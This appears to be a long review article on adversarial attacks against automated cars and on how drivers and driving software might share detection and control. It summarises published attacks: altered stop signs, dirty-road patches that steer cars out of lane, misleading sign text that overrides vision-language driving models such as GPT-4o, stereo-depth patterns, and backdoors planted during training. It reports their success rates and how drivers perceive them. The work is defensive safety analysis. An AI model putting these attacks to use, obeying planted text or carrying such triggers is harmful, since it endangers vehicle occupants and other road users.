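# Driver–AI collaboration as a response to adversarial attacks on automated vehicles

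## Automated driving, takeovers and the proposal for driver–AI collaboration

In driver–AI collaboration, a person and an automated car's software divide the work of watching the road, steering, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Many automated cars rely on the person as the backup. An adversarial attack, which deliberately manipulates an AI system's inputs to make it err, undermines this arrangement because the deceived software may not detect a problem and so may not prompt the person to take over.

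Suppose a car is travelling in slow motorway traffic with its automation switched on. The driver is reading messages on the centre screen, as the rules for this kind of car allow. Someone has altered a patch of road surface ahead. A person might take it for a repair, but the car's software detects lane markings that bend to the left, and the car starts to follow them towards the neighbouring lane. The car gives no warning because its software calculates that it is in the middle of its lane. The driver notices only on looking up or feeling the car move sideways, possibly too late.

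This is a physical-world attack. *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) describes such attacks as tampering with objects in the driving environment to cause AI errors. Other attacks target the sensor data directly. *MetAdv* (2025), a paper on a platform for testing automated vehicles, describes automated driving as still highly susceptible to both kinds, despite recent progress.

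### How the car drives, and what it asks of the driver

An automated driving system is the software that drives the car while automation is on. Engineers usually divide its work into five steps. Perception identifies lane lines, signs, vehicles and people from raw sensor data. Localization determines the car's position, often by matching sensor data to a detailed map. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, one of the few systems of its class to reach customers, used cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, a laser scanner (lidar), precise maps and a cloud connection for the early steps, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*.

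Each step uses the output of the one before. On the altered patch, perception puts the lane in the wrong place, planning draws a smooth path down the middle of that lane, and control follows the path accurately. Planning and control are both working as designed. A map could expose the error, but only if the software compares the map with the camera's lane lines and gives the map enough weight.

How much the driver can do about an adversarial attack depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of three actors: the human user, the driving automation system, and other vehicle systems. The level depends on who performs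 the driving task and who performs the fallback, which means taking over when the automation cannot continue.

At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but drivers must supervise constantly, whether or not their hands are on the wheel. BMW's motorway assistant allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h but is still Level 2 because the driver has to watch the traffic the whole time, according to Auto.cz. Tesla's new package for China is also Level 2, and the company tells drivers to keep both hands on the wheel, according to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*.

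At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. SAE International calls this person the fallback-ready user. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no human fallback within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day it is designed for. A person may still drive a Level 4 car outside those conditions.

Levels 3 and 4 are less distinct than they sound. When SAE International revised the scale in 2021, it made explicit that a Level 3 car may perform some fallback itself and that a Level 4 car may send its occupants some alerts. On the altered patch, the important difference is whether the driver has to watch the road. A Level 2 driver should be watching and so has a chance of catching the error. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so the design depends on the car detecting that it needs help.

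### Level 3 cars in 2026

The research proposal for driver–AI collaboration assumes Level 3 automation, which carmakers in Europe and the United States were withdrawing from in 2026. According to BMW's own overview, as reported by Auto.cz, the company offered Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to mid-2026. The system worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW left it out of the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand but is continuing development.

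Mercedes-Benz also pulled back from Level 3. Its Drive Pilot went on sale in Germany in May 2022 and eventually reached 95 km/h there, but the facelifted S-Class and EQS came without it, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. In the United States, it was the only certified Level 3 product available to drivers. According to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, it worked only on particular highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and required a subscription of $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Stellantis, the third maker with public Level 3 plans, shelved its system in 2025. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes the retreat to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and manufacturers' liability from Level 3 upwards.

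China has moved slightly in the other direction. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* reports that the country's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025. Changan's sedan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on certain Chongqing expressways, while BAIC's Arcfox may do so at up to 80 km/h on three Beijing routes. "For sale" may overstate how available the cars are. Tarantas News' *China greenlights Level 3 autonomous driving for Changan and BAIC EVs* (2025) reported that the rollout would go through the makers' own ride-hailing companies, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) announced plates for three cars.

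Few drivers at the end of 2026 are in the position of the driver in the opening scene, and most people who meet an altered road surface with automation on will be using Level 2. The scene will probably become more common. S&P Global notes that the UN rule for Level 3 lane keeping now extends to 130 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz says it is working on a successor to Drive Pilot for that speed, but has given no date. Volkswagen is aiming for Level 3 deliveries in China in the second half of 2027. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. Higher speeds increase the risk, because a car covers about 36 metres per second at 130 km/h, compared with about 17 at 60 km/h.

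### Takeover, awareness and trust

In a takeover, the driver resumes control from the automation, either unprompted or after a takeover request, the vehicle's signal that the driver must resume control. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance for the car industry by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, uses the term for both kinds, but much of the research it reviews concerns requested takeovers, including whether the signal should be a sound or a light, what the driver was doing beforehand, and how age affects the response. On the altered patch, only an unprompted takeover is possible.

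The time budget is the time between a takeover request, or the first visible sign of trouble, and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. Bloomfield and colleagues cite work suggesting that eight to ten seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably. A car at 60 km/h travels roughly 130 to 170 metres in that time. According to Rinnovabili's *Auto a guida autonoma, la Cina avanza sul livello 3*, China's new safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, in force from July 2027, requires the car to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not answered a request within ten seconds. This means the car brings itself to a safer state without the driver, in this case by pulling over and stopping with its hazard lights on.

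Designers can vary the time budget for takeovers they can anticipate. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two user studies in which people typed text or searched a display while a semi-automated car drove through rural and urban scenes. The researchers varied the time budget and the position of the display, and favoured adapting both, with more time and a head-up display (in the driver's line of sight) for harmless takeovers in complicated surroundings, and less time and a head-down display for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings. These findings do not apply directly to an attack that the car has not detected. In that case, the time budget starts when something first looks wrong, whether or not the driver is looking, and its length depends on the car's speed and how sharply the false lane leaves the real one.

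*Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving* (Walch, Colley and Weber, 2019), a short survey of ways drivers and automated cars can interact, reports from earlier literature that drivers with enough time to take over can still respond late or wrongly if their situation awareness is poor. This is one reason to measure more than the speed of a takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study, measures reaction time and both driver-rated and objective takeover quality, and relates all three to situation awareness and the driver's spare mental capacity.

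The standard account of situation awareness, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. A driver may perceive the altered patch and think nothing of it. To understand it, the driver has to know that the car's software could take the marks for a lane. To project, the driver has to work out that the car will therefore move left, and roughly when. An ordinary hazard such as a stopped lorry is much easier to recognise because it looks dangerous to anyone who sees it, while the patch looks harmless to a person and is dangerous because of how the software will interpret it.

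Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation. Drivers can trust a system too much or too little. Walch and colleagues note that drivers may learn to distrust a car that often hands back control, while a car that seldom does so encourages complacency and lets driving skills fade. Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that trust grows with experience of highly automated driving.

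This growth in trust may be reasonable for ordinary traffic. A driver whose car has held its lane for 10,000 kilometres has good evidence of how it handles clean road markings, but almost none of how it handles markings that somebody has tampered with. Trust that is correct on average can therefore be badly wrong on one stretch of road. Distrust does not guarantee safety either. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a case study from health informatics in which operators still made errors induced by the automation, even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said that they did not trust the technology. Those operators did different work from drivers, so the case is only a reason not to assume that sceptical drivers are safe.

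### Trading control, sharing it, and cooperating on decisions

Researchers use "collaboration" for several different arrangements. Walch and colleagues sort them by whether the car switches between automated and manual driving, how long the driver has to stay involved, and the level at which driver and car interact. They take the levels from an older division of driving into navigation (where to go), guidance (which manoeuvre to make) and control (how to move the wheel and pedals).

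Trading control, also called a control shift, means that the driving task passes between the driver and the car with a change of mode. Takeovers and handovers are both examples. The shift can be complete, or it can be partial, as when the driver takes over the steering and leaves the speed to the car.

Shared control means that the driver and the automation act on the vehicle at the same time, for example through the same steering wheel. The driver stays involved continuously, with no change of mode. One example is H-Mode, named after the way a rider and a horse both influence where they go. The driver can feel what the automation is doing, the automation can detect what the driver is doing, and the designer can vary how much influence the driver has.

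Walch and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean that the car keeps control of the wheel and pedals while the driver contributes to a decision in a short, self-contained exchange. In one case from their earlier work, the driver helps the car overtake when something blocks its sensors. Cooperation is attractive because the driver can supply judgement without suddenly having to steer after twenty minutes of reading.

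Flemisch and colleagues, whose framework Walch and colleagues discuss, treat shared control as the part of cooperation that happens at the wheel and pedals. Walch and colleagues keep the two separate because shared control occupies the driver all the time and cooperation only for moments. Separating them seems more useful when considering attacks, since most of the problem is whether anyone is paying attention when the car reaches the adversarial patch.

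With the altered patch, the three arrangements also differ in whether the car has to notice that something is wrong. A requested takeover depends on this, as does cooperation when the car starts the exchange. Shared control does not, because a driver with hands on the wheel might feel it turn the wrong way and hold it straight even if the car has detected nothing. But that driver has to stay involved for the entire trip, and so gives up the freedom that makes Level 3 worth paying for.

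### The Penn State project

In the summer of 2023, Yiqi Zhang in industrial engineering and Aiping Xiong in information sciences at Penn State won a grant to work on this problem. In their abstract, *Enhancing Situation Awareness of Adversary ML in Human-AI Collaboration for Safe Implementation* (2023), they aim to establish "a conceptual framework for driver-AI collaboration in response to adversarial attacks". They assume that attackers can cause dangerous errors in automated driving systems, and they point to recent research in which drivers showed little awareness that the AI was vulnerable. Earlier that year, Xiong had co-written a study with Claire Chen and Katherine Zhang of Purdue University on whether drivers can detect physical-world attacks and how they expect the car to behave afterwards.

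The project studies how the AI's capability and reliability affect drivers' situation awareness, trust and takeover performance across different attacks. Drivers who have seen the car make mistakes may watch it more closely than those who have seen it drive perfectly, so a car with a perfect record could be more dangerous on the altered patch. The project also compares central and distributed interfaces as ways to restore the driver's situation awareness. Zhang and Xiong do not define these terms in the abstract, but they probably mean putting the information in one place or spreading it over several displays or signals around the cabin. They expect the findings to guide the design of Level 3 vehicles.

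The project was small from the start. According to Penn State's *Center for Socially Responsible AI awards Big Ideas Grants to five projects*, the five winners shared just over $212,000 in seed money for early ideas and had up to two years to spend it.

No finished framework seems to have appeared. The *Research Overview* page of Yiqi Zhang's lab lists the project as ongoing and the framework as still to be developed. Only one later publication clearly belongs to the project, a poster by Li, Gao and colleagues titled *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, which gives preliminary results from a driving simulator. Penn State's *Yiqi Zhang* page also lists a 2025 review she co-wrote on situation awareness in drivers who regain control, but its title concerns takeovers in general. For now, anyone who wants such a framework has to assemble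 it from research that others did for other purposes.

Such a framework has to settle three questions. One is who should be responsible for detecting the attack, deciding what to do, and answering for the outcome. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. That seems right for the driver who was reading messages, but it doesn't settle who is responsible in the seconds after the driver grabs the wheel.

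Another question is what feedback the car should give the driver, and when. Drivers cannot help if they are not warned, but they will soon ignore the warnings if they get one at every worn lane marking. The remaining question is how to transfer control, including what should trigger the transfer if the car has not detected the attack, how much of the driving the driver should take over, and when the car can resume control. Returning control is difficult because the software is still vulnerable after the driver steers past an adversarial patch, and there may be another one further on.

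## How a deceived vehicle differs from a faulty one

A failed camera and false lane lines may both put a car in the wrong lane, but the driver is likely to get a warning only about the camera. The car can usually detect that its camera has failed. When it follows false lane lines, its camera and software are working, so there is no fault to detect.

### What counts as deception

A car is deceived when someone deliberately causes it to make a driving error by manipulating what its sensors pick up or the software that interprets their data. The equipment must still be running normally.

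In a sensor fault, the equipment is damaged or obstructed. A camera covered in mud produces a dark or blurred picture, and a dead radar sends nothing. The car can test for both faults without interpreting the road, for instance by checking that the picture has some contrast and that the radar is still sending data.

A Level 3 car that runs into heavy snow has left its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, even though nothing has broken and nobody has interfered. Cars can often detect this, because they measure their speed and position and can sense rain. An attack, however, can happen well inside those conditions. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied roads with clear lane lines, where lane-centring systems should work, and found that dirty road patches were not on any popular system's list of conditions it could not handle.

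Ordinary perception errors are hard to tell apart from deception. A shadow that the software mistakes for a lane line can produce the same output as a patch laid to cause that mistake, and every measurement inside the car may be the same too. But the errors tend to happen in different places. Shadows fall anywhere, mostly where a small swerve does little harm, while an attacker can choose a bend beside a concrete wall, where every passing car with the same software may make the same mistake. A low error rate over a million kilometres of ordinary road is therefore weak evidence of how the car will perform on a stretch that an attacker has prepared.

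Deception can cause a silent failure, which the vehicle neither detects nor announces, but many silent failures are accidents. Some deceptions give the car a reason to ask for help, for example when a sticker makes the software switch back and forth between two readings of a sign. In the moment, a driver who gets no warning is in the same position whether or not anyone intended the error. Intent matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether the car can safely resume, whether to warn other cars and who is responsible.

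If rain washes a streak of mud across the road and the software mistakes its edge for a lane line, the car has not been deceived, because no attacker is involved. This is true even if the car swerves exactly as it would under attack. Cars that judge distance with two cameras can also make the same error with or without an attacker. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), regularly spaced objects such as the bars of a fence can upset the calculation without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, treats the weakness as a safety problem for that reason.

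A faded sign is a deception if somebody scrubbed it so that cars would miss it, but not if the sun faded it. The camera might record the same image in both cases.

Whether a prank sticker on a stop sign counts as deceiving a vehicle depends on what the prankster wanted. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, print a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign and note that most people would not find it suspicious. If a teenager puts a band's sticker on a stop sign to amuse friends and a car then drives through the junction, the teenager has not deceived the car. It would be deception if the teenager had done it to see whether cars would drive through, even as a joke.

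The definition helps investigators, and designers deciding what to prepare for, but a car on the road cannot apply it because the car cannot measure intent. It can only respond to signs that its own output is wrong.

### Why the takeover request may never come

The worry about Level 3 cars rests on a short argument:

1. At Level 3, where the driver may look away, safety depends on the car detecting when it needs help.
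2. The car sends a takeover request only when something it monitors, such as its confidence or the agreement between its sensors, indicates trouble.
3. An attack can cause a dangerous error while everything the car monitors looks normal.
4. A deceived car may therefore never send the request, and the driver may not be looking.

The claim about Level 3 follows from SAE International's definition. The claim about monitoring is almost self-evident, since software cannot respond to something it does not detect. Most of the dispute is about whether an attack can leave everything looking normal.

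Eykholt and colleagues provide some evidence that a deceived vehicle can misread a sign with high confidence. They placed stickers on a stop sign and recorded how an image classifier labelled it from 15 positions, and how confident the classifier was in each possible label on a scale from 0 to 1. In 12 of the 15 positions, the classifier reported a speed limit of 80. Its confidence in that label ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 and was above 0.8 in ten of the twelve. A car that asked the driver for help only when confidence fell below 0.8 would not have asked in those ten.

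Backup systems can fail along with the systems they are supposed to check. When Sato and colleagues fed false lane positions to a real car, its lane-departure warning never sounded. The warning used the same lane detector as the steering, so it calculated that the car had not left the lane.

A similar test by Eykholt and colleagues on a second classifier weakens this argument, however. The classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph limit from every position, but with confidence of only 0.37 to 0.79. At its least certain, it gave 0.37 to the speed limit and 0.31 to the correct answer. The same 0.8 threshold would have flagged all 15 images. The threshold only helps if clean signs usually score above it, because otherwise the driver would get too many requests.

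The argument also weakens when a car has several independent ways to measure the same thing. A false lane line may contradict the map, and a false distance may contradict the radar. The car may not be able to tell which source is right, but the disagreement is enough to justify a takeover request. Sato and colleagues report that lane-centring systems relied mainly on the front camera, which makes them an easier target than a car with several kinds of sensor, such as BMW's Level 3 model. None of the tests in this section used a Level 3 car. They show that attacks can get past particular components, but not how often a complete Level 3 system would fail to issue a takeover request.

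An attack must also last for many camera frames to push a car out of its lane. Sato and colleagues calculate that an error in a single frame could move a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. Each additional frame gives a check another chance to catch the deception.

Finally, the car may behave so oddly that the driver notices without a request for help. Even a driver who is reading messages will probably feel sudden braking. The car still can't request help, but a failure that its software doesn't report can be obvious to the driver.

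### Four attacks by their effects

A wrong output from one component causes harm only if its effects reach the steering or the brakes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify attacks partly by the chain of failures that leads from the altered input to the failure of the whole system. Researchers have traced some attacks much further along this chain than others.

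The best-known attack alters a stop sign so that software misreads it but people still read it correctly. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on two classifiers they had built themselves. They filmed with a smartphone and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, and no car acted on the results. The classifier with the lower confidence scores misread all the still images and 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The other misread 80% of the still images as the speed limit they had chosen, and it misread 87.5% of the frames. When the researchers cropped less precisely, the average rates fell to about 70% and 60%.

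Tests on production cars have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test on four 2023 and 2024 car models from best-selling brands in the American market. They reproduced three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and tried 30 combinations of method, sign and car, three times each. The attacks worked every time in two combinations, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

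Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars retained a sign after detecting it, even when the researchers hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Memory can also help the attacker, since a car that detects a fake sign once may retain it.

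These tests used attacks designed to hide signs from the cars, not to make the cars misread them, and the cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The results are good evidence that published attacks do not transfer easily to production cars, but weaker evidence about an attacker who can buy the target car and practise on it.

Sato and colleagues tested altered road patches, called dirty-road patches, on OpenPilot, open-source Level 2 software that owners can install in ordinary cars. The researchers added the patch digitally to 80 scenarios from recorded drives, and the simulated car left its lane in at least 97.5% of them. It left the lane in 0.9 seconds on average, while the researchers put the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard at 2.5 seconds.

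They then tested separate parts of the chain. When they placed a one-twelfth-scale printed road in front of the OpenPilot camera, the software steered 24.5 degrees left with the attack and 0.9 degrees right without it. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. Finally, they drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes placed just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The Camry's forward-collision warning sounded in five of the crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never engaged.

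In the Camry test, the researchers fed false lane positions directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The test shows only that the car's other safety features did not prevent a crash once the lane positions were wrong. It does not show whether a full-size patch would fool the lane detector in a moving car, and the evidence on that comes from the simulation and the scale model. The researchers also assumed free-flowing traffic. BMW limited its Level 3 system to slow traffic, where the car in front may hide much of the road surface.

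Some newer driving software uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that misleading text on a sign in the scene could override the model's decision. One test used DriveLM, in which the model answers a series of questions about the road before it chooses a manoeuvre. The attack produced the answer the attacker wanted in 81.8% of cases with GPT-4o and about 55% with InternVL, a smaller open model.

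InternVL sometimes gave the attacker's answer even without the sign. On pictures the researchers had not used to prepare the attack, it did so 33% of the time with no sign and 51% of the time with the sign. GPT-4o went from 2% to 82%, so the sign clearly made the difference to its answers. GPT-4o was better at reading text and also easier to mislead with it.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it was to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. They did not test a production vehicle, and neither of the general-purpose models had been tuned for driving.

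GPT-4o's explanations are more interesting for shared control than the success rates. In one case, it described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as its reason for proceeding. In a DriveLM example, the model identified pedestrians on the crossing but still chose to turn towards them. A separate check comparing the description with the chosen action might have caught both errors, because the software had detected the danger. OpenPilot had much less information to work with when its lane lines were wrong.

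A stereo camera estimates distance by matching the same point in two pictures taken from slightly different positions. Repeating patterns can cause false matches. In the University of Florida's tests, a pattern on the back of a vehicle made part of that vehicle appear close enough to trigger automatic braking in the car using the camera. Such braking mainly endangers the people in the car behind. The tests used simulation and a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site. The researchers found the weakness across several sensors, algorithms and AI models, but the university's announcement gives no success rates.

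The opposite error, in which an obstacle appears too far away or disappears, is probably more dangerous to the car's own occupants. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports causing this error outside the laboratory in the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle with cameras mounted at roughly SUV height approached printed patches and stopped two metres away. It carried no lidar, so the researchers had to judge the errors against estimated distances. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tests a whole driving system, the open-source platform Baidu Apollo. Without the attack, Apollo's car detected the vehicle ahead, slowed down and changed lanes. The attack makes a vehicle blend into the background of the depth map, which removes the reason to slow down. If the car doesn't depend on cameras alone,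 its radar or lidar would probably expose either error.

Of these four attacks, only the one on signs ever worked against a production car's own built-in system in these published tests, and it usually failed. The Camry was a production car, but it was running added software and receiving injected errors. The Florida team used a real vehicle but did not identify the model in its announcement.

### A backdoor that the driver cannot see

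All four attacks leave something on or beside the road that a person could look at. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in the software, usually during training, and it stays dormant until a particular trigger is present. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that drives safely until a football appears in the street, then issues an instruction to accelerate. Standard tests would miss the backdoor unless they included a football.

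*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that is even harder to find. It targets a "SuperNet", a large network that contains many smaller ones and switches between them as conditions change. A car might use a slower, more accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. The attack affects one chosen subnetwork and leaves most of the others behaving normally. It succeeded about 99% of the time when that subnetwork was active.

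The researchers used the storm as an illustration, but they tested VillainNet only on two collections of images, one of them of German traffic signs, and never on a vehicle. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* goes well beyond these tests when it describes attackers taking control of a car and holding its passengers hostage. The announcement also calls the backdoor nearly undetectable and compares the search to finding a needle among 10 quintillion straws. According to the paper, a defender would have to test 66 subnetworks on average, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. That is much more work than testing one, but it sounds feasible for a carmaker if its detection method works on each subnetwork.

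*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a trial of a different backdoor on a pre-release commercial autonomous vehicle, whose maker the researchers do not name. The vehicle's camera data contained a recognised trigger in eight of ten runs.

Backdoors stretch the definition of deception a little. The software runs exactly as the carmaker installed it, but the attacker influenced what the carmaker installed, so both the carmaker and the car have been deceived. In the VillainNet experiments, the trigger was a visible mark in the image, and a driver might well notice such a mark on a sign. But the driver would have no reason to connect it with a weakness in the software, and even an attentive driver with perfect eyesight could learn of the backdoor only from what the car did next.

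### What the car can detect, what the driver can see, and how long they have

For driver–AI collaboration, how an attack works matters less than who might catch it in time. The table compares the five attacks on that basis. Several entries are judgements based on the experiments above, because few of the researchers measured detection or how much time a driver would have to react.

| Attack and its effect | Can the vehicle detect it? | Can the driver see it? | How long is there to act? |
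|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign: the car misses or misreads it | Sometimes. Confidence may drop, or a map or an earlier detection may contradict the reading | Yes, as a defaced stop sign | Roughly 2 seconds at 50 km/h after the car should have begun slowing |
| Dirty-road patch: the car steers out of its lane | Not from the deceived lane detector; a map or another sensor might reveal it | Yes, but it looks like a repair or dirt | About 0.9 seconds from the first effect, in Sato and colleagues' tests |
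| Misleading text: the car proceeds or turns when it should stop | Possibly. The model may describe the danger and still proceed | Yes, if the driver can read it and realises that the car may obey it | Not measured; probably very short at a crossing |
| Distorted distance: the car brakes for nothing or fails to slow | Probably, if radar or lidar also measures the distance | Yes, as a harmless pattern | Almost none before sudden braking; longer if the obstacle seems too far away |
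| Dormant backdoor: the car errs when a trigger appears | Unlikely while driving; testing before sale may find it | Perhaps the trigger, but not the weakness | Depends on the error |

The figure for the stop sign is a rough calculation. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking about 48 metres before the line if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, or about 16 metres before it if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers the 32 metres between those points in 2.3 seconds, slightly less than the 2.5-second reaction time that Sato and colleagues use, so a driver who waits to see whether the car slows down will often be too late. A driver who reads the sign from further away has more time, but has to suspect that the car might ignore it.

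Burbano and colleagues found that the text attack also worked with signs in Chinese and Spanish, so a driver may look straight at the instruction without understanding it. Even a driver who can read a sign telling traffic to proceed might think it is meant for somebody else.

The dirty-road patch is the worst of the five attacks for a driver who relies on taking over. It looks ordinary, the warning system can make the same error as the car, and the car leaves its lane long before the eight to ten seconds that a comfortable takeover requires. Even a driver watching the road would usually react too late once the car began to swerve. Preventing the crash would require the driver or the car to act before the patch took effect, or something other than the driver to stop the swerve.

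## What drivers notice and understand during an attack

To act before a dirty-road patch takes effect, a driver has to see what looks like ordinary dirty asphalt and realize that it is about to affect the car's steering. Researchers have used pictures, videos and simulators to test how much of this people can do.

### Four steps that can come apart

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign that someone has altered with stickers. The driver might work out four things:

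1. The sign looks odd.
2. The car's software may misread it.
3. The car will therefore drive into the junction without stopping.
4. Somebody altered the sign to make this happen.

The first three match Endsley's levels of situation awareness, applied to the software as well as to the road. The fourth matters mainly afterwards.

A driver who gets one step right may still fail at the next. Almost anyone can see stickers on a sign, but people read such signs without trouble and have little reason to think a car can't. Drivers can also skip steps. Someone who never notices the stickers may still notice that the car isn't slowing down and correctly predict that it will run the sign. A driver can also get all four steps right and still not brake, because they hesitate or the time budget has run out.

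### Judging the car from a picture

In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 281 people from a university's research participant pool and analysed the answers of the 205 who passed two attention checks. These were mostly students, and their average age was about 22. Each participant saw a picture of a clean stop sign and one of a stop sign altered by the method of Eykholt and colleagues, without being told of any tampering. For each picture, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it showed a stop sign and that current AI technology would classify it as one.

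| Average agreement, out of 5 | Clean sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a stop sign | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Current AI would classify it as a stop sign | 4.50 | 4.15 |

Participants correctly expected the alteration to give the AI more trouble than it gave them, but they lowered the AI's rating by only 0.35 points. In the laboratory results that the researchers used as a benchmark, the AI's accuracy fell from 100% on the clean sign to 0% on the altered one.

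Garcia and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the AI and so trust it too much in some conditions. Their conclusion is fair for the laboratory classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues fooled. But the survey asked about "current AI technology", and when Wang and colleagues later tried published sign attacks on four production cars, most of the attacks failed. A rating of 4.15 may be about right for those cars, although the students probably did not know this.

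A general understanding of AI did not seem to help participants judge the altered sign. Those who said they understood AI in driving better also trusted it more (rank correlation 0.41, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly), but they did not rate the AI significantly lower on the altered sign. Only trust in AI for driving was related to that rating, with participants who trusted the AI more expecting it to cope better (correlation 0.27).

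Zhang and colleagues extended this kind of test to road surfaces and to the third step, predicting how the car will drive. They recruited 100 American car owners online, 88 of whom had never driven an automated vehicle. Each participant saw pictures of a stop sign and a road surface, with and without tampering. On a seven-point scale, participants rated whether they and the AI could each make out the sign or the lane lines, and whether a human driver and the AI would each get through safely.

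Participants rated both detection and safe driving much lower for the altered pictures than for the clean ones. They rated the AI below human drivers overall. With the altered pictures, they clearly doubted that the AI could detect the stop sign, but not that it could detect lane lines on the dirty road. They also thought the AI would drive more safely on the dirty road than at the altered sign.

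Published evidence suggests that the dirty-road patch is more effective than attacks on signs, the opposite of what participants expected. Sato and colleagues' patch almost always worked in simulation, while production cars resisted most attacks on signs. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the public may have heard of the stop-sign research. Participants may also have driven over dirty roads without trouble and expected the car to do the same.

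These ratings are only a loose measure of what people noticed. The road question was whether the picture showed the lane lines "clearly", so a low rating may mean only that dirt covered the lines. Average ratings of the AI stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale, and the researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the attacks. But somebody could know that such attacks exist and still expect this car to handle this sign. Participants also judged still pictures with no other task to do, which is much easier than spotting a sign from a moving car.

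### What people thought had happened

After the pictures, Zhang and colleagues showed each participant one of two simulated drives of about 11 seconds, chosen at random. They asked participants to imagine being in the car and having to supervise it. Supervising the car is closer to Level 2 than to Level 3, the level the researchers had in mind.

In the dirty-road video, which 43 people watched, the patch takes effect after five seconds, and the car swerves left into an oncoming truck. In the stop-sign video, which 57 people watched, the car fails to recognise an altered sign and overshoots it without hitting anything.

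In accounts they wrote afterward, 28 of the 43 people in the dirty-road group (65.1%) correctly blamed some malfunction, error or confusion in the AI, and 19 (44.2%) said it had misread the lane lines. More than half mentioned the condition of the road, and several mistook the patch for ice or water. One thought black ice had made the car swerve into the truck.

Anyone who has driven in winter might sensibly mistake the attack for ice, and would then at least slow down, but the mistake could also lead to the wrong response. Drivers should steer and brake gently on ice because the tyres lose their grip. On a dirty-road patch, the tyres grip normally and the software is steering the car off course, so the driver has to take the wheel and steer back at once. A driver who blames ice also has no reason to distrust the automation once the weather improves.

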